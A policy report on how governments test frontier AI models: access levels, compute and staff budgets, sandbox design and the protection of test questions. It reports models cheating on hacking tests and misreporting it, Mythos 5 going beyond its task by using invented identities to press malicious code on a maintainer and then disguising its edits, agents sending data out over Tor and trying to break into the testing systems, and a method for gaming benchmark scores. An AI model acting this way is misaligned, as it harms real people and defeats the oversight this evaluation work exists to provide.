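Since the joint reports on Claude and o1 in 2024, the national institutes have shared methods more visibly than results. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it began in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, where they compared tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents. They also completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

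Britain has also given away much of its testing software. Several other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. The AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook describes a complete five-layer testing platform, with links to code, for organisations that want to build "their own AISI". Sharing software makes results easier to compare than they were in the 2024 tests, when each team had built its own agents. But it also makes a second tester less useful as a check, because a fault in the software could distort both sets of results in the same way, and the two governments would take their agreement as confirmation.

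Findings are shared less openly. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that results from UK AISI's tests feed into its daily dealings with companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", but does not name the counterparts. A country with no agreement of its own may therefore learn something about a model before release if the UK or the United States chooses to share it and the developer's confidentiality terms allow it. But it has no right to be told, and membership of the network does not appear to give it one.

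Another way to get access to a model is through a developer's partner programme, though the US government reportedly has a say over who joins, under a scheme that The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* calls Gold Eagle.

After release, any government can buy access to a public model and test it, and it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. When the AI Security Institute measured cyber capabilities, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A country shut out of testing before release could use this gap to plan. If a closed model released in January turns out to be good at hacking, anyone may be able to download a similar model between May and August. The country would have a few months to prepare for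 attackers using open models, but no warning before release of what the closed model can do.

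## What testers are given, and what they have found

A government that waits for a model's public release to test it has the same access as a customer. Its testers must work within usage limits and through the developer's filters. Governments with early access usually get more, and the extent of their access largely determines what they can conclude.

The vocabulary for levels of access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued early on that testers who can only query a model will miss too much. It defined black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights (trained parameters). Grey-box access lies between the two, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

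*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, and its labels differ from the older ones. The 2024 paper classed further training of a model as white-box access, but the 2026 paper classes the ordinary form of it as grey-box. A tester promised "grey-box access" therefore doesn't know whether it includes training, so an access agreement should list what the testers may do.

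### Access to the model

Testers with ordinary query access send prompts through the developer's programming interface and read the answers. Without it, nobody outside the company can find out before launch whether a model has dangerous abilities. A developer that withholds even this access saves staff time and protects its launch date.

If the testers run the model as an agent on their own machines, they also see every command it issues, which helps them detect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and that the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some searched the web for the answer. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. A tester who counted only correct answers could have credited the models with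 skills they had not used.

Querying a model gives weak evidence of what it cannot do. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Deeper access would have solved only part of the problem, because METR also lacked tasks hard enough to make the model fail.

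Testers need a version of a model with reduced safeguards to find out how much a user could do after getting past the filters. The UK AI Security Institute recently placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had fairly strong security controls, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

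A customer could not have repeated this test reliably, since the public version's safeguards might have interfered. The result is a warning about what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards, or with a later open model of similar ability, rather than evidence of what a customer can do with the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

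Developers have reasons to be careful with versions that lack safeguards. A thief or dishonest tester could use such a model to help with an attack, and the model can also do damage when neither is involved. In an incident that UK AISI reported in August 2026, it was testing Mythos 5's hacking skill with internet access deliberately switched on and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

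Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The full text helps testers to tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, refused, or held back. A developer's likely reason for withholding it is that competitors could train their own models on it. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. Older models sometimes revealed in it that they had recognised who was talking to them, but in newer ones this is no longer visible, as Jacob Steinhardt of the AI laboratory Transluce explains in an article by Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

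Testers can also ask for the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next word as it writes. These help them measure behaviour that is too rare to turn up in ordinary samples. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it, but one who has the probabilities can see it at once. The method works less well for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous content in many ways. Developers hesitate to share the probabilities because an expert can use them to work out a model's size and details of its architecture.

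The right to train the model further lets testers look for abilities that prompts don't bring out. They train it briefly on examples of a task and test it again. If its score jumps, the ability was probably there already. A score that stays low after a serious attempt is much better evidence of inability than a low score from prompting alone. Charnock and colleagues consider this right especially valuable for models that users can modify, such as open-weight models, since attackers will be able to train them further too. Developers worry that the training data and the methods for getting around their safeguards could leak.

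Testers who have a model's weights can observe and alter the signals inside it as it runs. They need this access to look for behaviour that none of their prompts trigger, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Charnock and colleagues report that methods that only query the model have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Even with the weights, failing to find hidden behaviour does not prove that it is absent.

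The main objection to sharing a model's weights is the risk of theft, which is serious because anyone who copies them has the whole product and can run it without the developer's filters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which testers can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. By January 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried out software that protects each side's secrets during testing, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

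### Documents, staff and time

Outsiders learn little about the rest of a company by testing one of its models. A developer may have several unreleased versions in internal use, some with fewer restrictions than the public product. Outsiders need internal documents, and people who can explain them, to find out about these versions or to check whether the developer followed its own safety rules.

The simplest form of disclosure is a yes-or-no statement. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful if true, but METR had no way to check it. A full internal test report would let outsiders see how much effort the company had put into testing and whether it had left out awkward results, but it might also contain trade secrets and descriptions of weaknesses that an attacker could use. Developers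 also worry that auditors who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could black out proprietary, security-sensitive or legally privileged passages, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

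Chiodo thinks that any such right defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because some details of a model's weaknesses should stay secret. But readers of a blacked-out report can't tell whether a passage was removed for that reason. One remedy is to give the complete text to somebody outside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that boards and, in some cases, regulators should receive it.

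Access also includes time with the model. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is about four weeks and close to the 30-day maximum in the American order. In one week, testers can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The testers of o1 had to work around its trouble with tools, and such workarounds would take up much of a one-week test.

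### Assurance levels

In a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions about a company, given the access the auditors had.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
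| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, filters on or off, a little internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews; months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; rules that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
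| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and the authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

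The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests to check that they happened as described, which the paper loosely estimates raises the price from a few hundred thousand dollars to a million or more. The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but the paper says they might become so during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

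Several of those authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if companies followed this advice, but they also give current practice a low rating, and that includes their own employers' work. One weakness of the scale is that it rests on reasoning and on the experience of other industries. Auditors have not yet done enough AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits to show how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds.

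Government tests don't fit neatly on the AAL scale. UK AISI has received models without any guardrails, which is more access than an AAL-1 auditor can expect, but it has had to finish some tests within a week and has mostly reported on models, not companies. A designer can avoid this mismatch by setting the kind of access, the amount of information and the time allowed separately. Charnock and colleagues do this in their taxonomy, but the three access levels they derive from it combine the kind of access with the amount of information.

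### What the government tests have found

The joint British and American test of o1 in December 2024 mainly measured the model's capabilities. By 2025 the institutes were also attacking developers' products to find flaws that the developers could fix.

Researchers at CAISI found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a web browser and other programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the weaknesses were "useless" to an attacker because of other protections. The researchers then combined the weaknesses with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent half the time, CyberScoop reported. According to NIST, CAISI's work with UK AISI led to security improvements at OpenAI.

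This attack worked against the finished product with its defences on and did not depend on a reduced-safeguards model or classified knowledge, so a skilled outsider could in principle have found it after launch. The arrangement probably helped mainly because the researchers were friendly and in direct contact with engineers who had already dismissed the separate flaws.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI, from May to August 2025, depended more on special access. It aimed to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute test models without guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that testers found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and attributes "the real breakthrough" to the institute's access to the system's internal reasoning.

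A private group of 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also submitted 110 attacks to OpenAI. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and engineers put fixes in place before launch. So people outside government can also find serious weaknesses if they have early access. The case for a government tester is stronger where the developer would hesitate to give a private group the version without guardrails, or where judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge.

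Anthropic let both institutes attack Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They tested several successive versions before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, their findings helped the company strengthen its defences. Outsiders could have attacked only the released system, and weaknesses are easier to fix in earlier versions. Anthropic and the institutes all have an interest in showing that their collaboration works, so a measurement of how much longer an attack took after the fixes would be better evidence than their praise.

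*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute measured the model's hacking ability in April 2026. The institute first gave the model hacking puzzles at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

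The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly protected systems that an attacker has already entered, because its network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial ones. The report does not state how long the institute had access or mention any change that Anthropic made in response. It advises other organisations to install security updates and control who can log in to their systems.

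Only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview at the time, so the public could not have repeated the test. The partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Some partners published their own impressions, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, while the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. These reports concern finding flaws, whereas the British simulation tested whether the model could carry out an attack. The institute could also run the same test on several companies' models while selling none of them, which most partners could not do.

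### When the released model is not the tested one

These April figures soon turned out to describe the wrong version. Developers save a model at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. After its first report, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

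Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from a much stronger "April" version, which it says Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Together with the institute's two reports, this implies that the first British results understated the capabilities of a model that companies were already using.

The rise from three successes to six is not conclusive alone. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, the newer one would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The industrial simulation and Epoch AI's wider comparison make it much more likely that the difference is real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some people who called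 Mythos Preview overhyped had been looking at results for the early version.

A government could make the same mistake with worse consequences. For example, a rule restricting any model that completed the network in at least half its attempts would have restricted the later checkpoint but not the early one.

A model can also change without further training. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in what surrounds it, such as the developer's standing instructions, the filters or the tools it may use. If a developer tests a model without web access and then adds web access at launch, the risks may differ even though the weights are the same.

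An access agreement should set out in advance how to handle changes made to a model after testing. It must identify the tested version exactly, including its instructions, tools, filters and settings. It should require the developer to report any further training, new tool or loosened filter between the test and the release, and to let the testers repeat an agreed set of tasks. Published results should name the tested version and lapse if it changes materially. Testers should keep access to the old checkpoint for a while so that others can check their work.

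Late changes to a model are hard to schedule around. If testers have 30 days with a model and the developer delivers an improved checkpoint on day 27, the testers have time to repeat only a few tasks. If every change restarted the 30 days, developers would have to stop improving the model during the review, or would be tempted to call large changes small. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee testers at least a week with the version meant for release and allow minor changes with notice. The American framework reportedly favors launch-ready models, which makes late changes less likely.

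After launch, testers can check whether the public model is the one they tested by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the statistical patterns, or signatures, of the answers. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to develop such signatures. The testers need a copy of the tested version with its normal safeguards on, because a model with reduced safeguards will differ from the public one even if the developer has changed nothing else. A mismatch would show that the developer had changed something, and the testers would then have to repeat their tasks to find out whether the change had made the model more dangerous.

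## Evaluation compute, secure facilities and staff

A tester who has to repeat tasks on every late version of a model needs computing power to run them, called evaluation compute, and people to read the results. A tester with generous access but too few machines or specialists will learn much less than the access agreement seems to allow.

### Budgets, staff and public computers

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, or roughly $88 million, which roughly matches the AP's ratio.

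The difference in testing capacity is probably smaller than that, because UK AISI spends part of its money on research into alignment and societal resilience, while CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have to develop the benchmarks.

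The British budget is also growing. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 16 times CAISSI's annual allocation. If it were spread over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year.

UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many came from the companies whose models they test, including OpenAI and Google. They know how these models are built, which is hard to learn elsewhere, but some may hope to return to those companies.

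The Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" and reports departures. A director hired in April was fired within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an assumed figure), $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

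UK AISI has priority access to a public computing pool worth more than £1.5 billion, made up of the UK's AI Research Resource and its exascale supercomputing programme. The institute's page gives the value of the whole pool, but not how many chips or hours the institute can use. UK AISI can use the pool for open-weight models, its own research and the simulated networks that agents attack. The pool is less useful for testing closed models before release, because UK AISI can't run them there unless the developer hands over the weights. Until then, the speed of its tests depends on the developer's servers.

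### Illustration: how long one set of tests takes

Suppose a tester has 100 long tasks and wants ten attempts at each, with eight hours per attempt. That makes 8,000 hours of running time. With 50 attempts running at once, the work takes 160 hours, or about a week of a 30-day window. Starting again after finding a better prompt or repairing a broken tool would take more time.

| Attempts running at once | Time for all 1,000 attempts |
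|---|---|
| 10 | 800 hours, about 33 days |
| 50 | 160 hours, about a week |
| 112 | 72 hours, three days |

With ten attempts at once, the tests would not finish within the American window. The last row shows what UK AISI would need if American agencies took their full 30 days first and the developer's partner stage lasted only three days. An access agreement should therefore fix the number of simultaneous sessions as well as the number of days. Ten days with 50 sessions allow more testing (12,000 hours) than 30 days with ten sessions (7,200 hours).

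Cost is a fairly small obstacle to testing a single model. Judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 break-in to the Zero Energy network, an eight-hour attempt would cost about $75, and all 1,000 attempts would cost $75,000. But at the recent pace of about six new models every three months, testing a year's 24 models this way would cost $1.8 million, nearly a fifth of CAISSI's allocation, and would cover only one set of tasks in one field.

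The demand on staff time may be a bigger problem. Models sometimes cheat, so somebody has to check how they reached their answers. If a specialist spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 records, that would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Software can pick out the suspicious records, but testers then have to trust its selection.

A tester can save time by stopping each attempt early, but this makes the result less reliable. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised these limits, models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber collection only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish.

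The institute also measured each model's time horizon, defined as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a low limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

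Giving all 1,000 attempts 50 million tokens each would take up to 50 billion tokens, 20 times as many as the lower limit allows. Not every test needs this many. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code it has written. A sensible tester would try several limits on a few tasks, see where the scores level off, and publish the limit along with the score. If scores are still rising at the highest limit, the result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

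### Illustration: what a clean record can rule out

The second calculation concerns failures that never show up in testing. If *p* is the chance that a model does something dangerous in any one run, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, this value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

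So a model that completes 1,000 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. At 0.3%, the model would fail 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the tester would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take 200 days at eight hours each with 50 running at once.

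The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but the 1,000 attempts in the first illustration are not. They are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a model that behaves well once on a task will probably do so again. If all ten attempts at a task always had the same result, the tester would effectively have only 100 observations, and the limit would be 3%. The right figure is between 0.3% and 3%. Adding tasks would help more than repeating the same ones, but good tasks take specialists a long time to write.

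Testers can still avoid unnecessary runs. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that ends a series of runs once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It would save less on tests with few planned repetitions. The tool requires more data when a model's success rate appears to be below 1%, because the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success. It therefore frees computing power for the search for rare events but does little to reduce the computing power that search needs.

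### Where the model runs

Testing an AI agent requires one set of computers to run the model and another to provide the sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer in which the agent carries out its commands. The two sets can be in different buildings and belong to different organisations. Hosting arrangements differ mainly in who operates the computers that run the model.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model and the tester sends it prompts. The tester needs no expensive chips and can start as soon as the developer opens an account. But every prompt passes through the developer's servers, which could record it. Whatever an agent reads in the sandbox also passes through those servers, because the testing software sends the model a record of the session so far. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's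 name and the identity of a staff member, despite countermeasures. A government that puts secret material in a sandbox should assume that the model's host could see it.

The developer can also close the account at any time, by its own choice or at a government's request, and the White House reportedly made such a request in September 2026. The developer can also slow the tests by limiting how many sessions run at once.

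In the second arrangement, the tester runs the model on government machines. The developer can't read the test questions or stop a test halfway, and the tester can return to the same version months later. The government has to pay for enough chips to run the largest models and keep them free for launches whose dates it doesn't control. It also has to protect the weights from theft. Theft isn't a concern for open-weight models, but for closed models the risk is serious enough that a developer who isn't legally required to share the weights will probably refuse, or share only those of an older or smaller model.

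The third possibility is a secure facility that neither side fully controls. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the tester supplies encrypted questions, and the two are combined only inside hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The software that Anthropic and UK AISI tried out on small systems is a step towards this. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the hardware and agree in advance on who can stop a test and for what reasons.

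| | Developer hosts the model | Government machines | Shared secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer, if it gives free access; otherwise the tester, as a customer | The government | Both sides, or whoever they agree on |
| Who can see the questions | The tester, and the developer if it keeps and reads records | The tester | The tester, if the protections work |
| Who could switch access off | The developer | The government; the developer can only withhold the next model | Either side or the operator, depending on the agreement |
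| What needs protection | The questions, and the tester's account if it unlocks a reduced-safeguards model | The weights | The weights, the questions and the system that separates them |

Developers sometimes pay for a public body's computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The offer isn't for UK AISI's tests, but at about three times the institute's annual budget, it gives an idea of how much a developer could contribute. A tester that relied on such credits would have to cut back its tests whenever the developer gave fewer. Credits are safer if the developer commits them for several years and has no say in how the tester spends them.

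For now, developer hosting is the realistic choice for most closed models. A government can make up for some of the weaknesses of this arrangement with guaranteed capacity, a ban on keeping records of prompts and a notice period before access ends. But the government still has to provide a sandbox, and UK AISI found out in July 2026 how much can go wrong with a sandbox.

### The UK AISI incident

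The incident in which Mythos 5 affected real people began as a comparison by UK AISI of a new simulated network with an older one. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two networks, using sandboxes in its own research environment. Cyber safeguards were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 of the runs and took 19 separate actions against real people and organisations.

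Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

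The remaining two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them. Even if those five all behaved alike, their rate could still be as high as about 7% by the 3/*n* rule, so their clean runs are weak evidence that they were safer. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind.

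On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no system for watching this test as it ran, so it relied on general security monitoring to catch the behaviour.

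The agents reached the outside world through a connection that the institute had opened for them. None broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

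### What a secure test environment needs

A public body that tests models' hacking skills needs an environment that it controls, with its own network, records and means of shutting a test down. Leaving such tests to developers wouldn't obviously be safer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. A tester working in a developer's sandbox would also depend on the developer to record what the agent did, which would remove much of the benefit of outside testing.

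This happened in an environment that UK AISI already owned, so a testing body also needs a security team like AISI's, which could recognise odd traffic and act on it within minutes. A body with CAISI's budget would have to pay for such a team out of the same $10 million that pays for its testers, or borrow one from an agency such as the NSA.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests, it promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three, which it described as the first phase of the work.

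The first change was tighter control of internet access. The institute already used detailed network controls in its other tests and committed to adding them to its cyber ranges, where staff would have to justify internet access each time. The second was real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. The third was a review of how the institute designs its tests, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Designers are now supposed to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

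These changes address the causes the institute identified, but it is harder to judge from its own account whether they are sufficient. In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

Less internet access also makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can go online. Testers can address this by simulating the outside world as well. On 28 September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Because the targets were simulated, no real maintainer had to catch the malicious code. But a model may notice that the targets are fake and behave differently.

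Other governments have since published advice on the same problem. In October, American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA issued voluntary guidance that urges frontier developers to strengthen their sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The Australian government followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it only short-lived passwords and keys that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is sound advice, since some tests begin by switching off some of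 those safeguards.

The riskiest British tests were on hold for about two months, long enough for around four new models to come out at the recent pace of releases. Demanding cyber tests were evidently running again by 2 December, when *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the Zero Energy results. A country with a single testing body should plan for such a pause by keeping a second, separate environment or by agreeing with another country's institute to take over urgent tests. The developer would have to accept the substitute in advance, because a new access agreement would probably not be ready before the launch.

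## Who writes and keeps the held-out tests

Governments keep the questions and answers of a held-out test from developers because a model trained on the questions can repeat answers that it could not have worked out. A second institute can take over an urgent test only if it has the questions, but each additional holder makes a leak more likely.

Leaked questions can raise or lower a score. Developers want high scores on tests of ordinary skill, and a model that could answer half the questions without having seen them will score about 60% instead of 50% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). On a test of dangerous skill, a developer that fears restrictions wants a low score, and it could train the model to refuse or fail only the leaked questions. The model would then look safer than it is, and an attacker who worded a request differently might still get help.

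### How the questions get out

The simplest way for test questions to leak is for someone to publish them. All 40 hacking challenges that the American institute used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 were public. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, so Anthropic could have trained on the challenges without meaning to. Authors of published tests often add a canary string, a unique run of random characters, to each file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the file, and testers can check whether a model can complete the string. The method fails when somebody copies, translates or rewords a question without including the string.

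Unpublished questions still reach a developer that hosts the model and records the prompts. Government testers' prompts are easy to pick out when they come from a special account. Staff who routinely use recorded prompts to improve the filters would tune them to the test, even without intending to cheat. Testers can hide the real questions among decoys. With nine decoys for every real question, a prompt copied at random would be real only a tenth of the time, but the tests would need ten times the computing power.

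Testers also deliberately share questions with developers. When UK AISI or CAISI breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the developer how, so that the developer can fix the weakness. Afterwards, the same attack is a poor measure of how well the safeguards hold in general. To help with fixes and also measure progress, a tester needs a separate set of questions for each.

A developer can use reported scores to raise its result on a test even when the questions stay hidden. If a test has 600 yes-or-no questions, the developer could submit 100 sets of random answers and learn the exact score of each. Most sets will have between 276 and 324 correct answers. The developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, which leaves the sets slightly better than chance, at about 51.6% on average. Choosing the most common answer to each question across the 100 sets gives a score of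 about 63%, even if the developer's system has no ability in the subject. With only five submissions, the same method would give about 53%.

Developers are more likely to do something like this accidentally, by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best. If 20 versions were equally good, with a true score of 67%, the highest-scoring one could land three or four points above that by luck. So a tester should limit how many scores each developer gets and publish the number with the result.

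The model under test can also try to get the answers. According to the AI Security Institute, one model tried this during a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and no information leaked.

### Developers who pay for the test

A developer that funds a test may get the questions as part of the agreement. The best-known dispute over this concerned FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this report that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

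Some mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that the contract had barred disclosure until around the launch of o3. He wrote that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set to check OpenAI's results independently.

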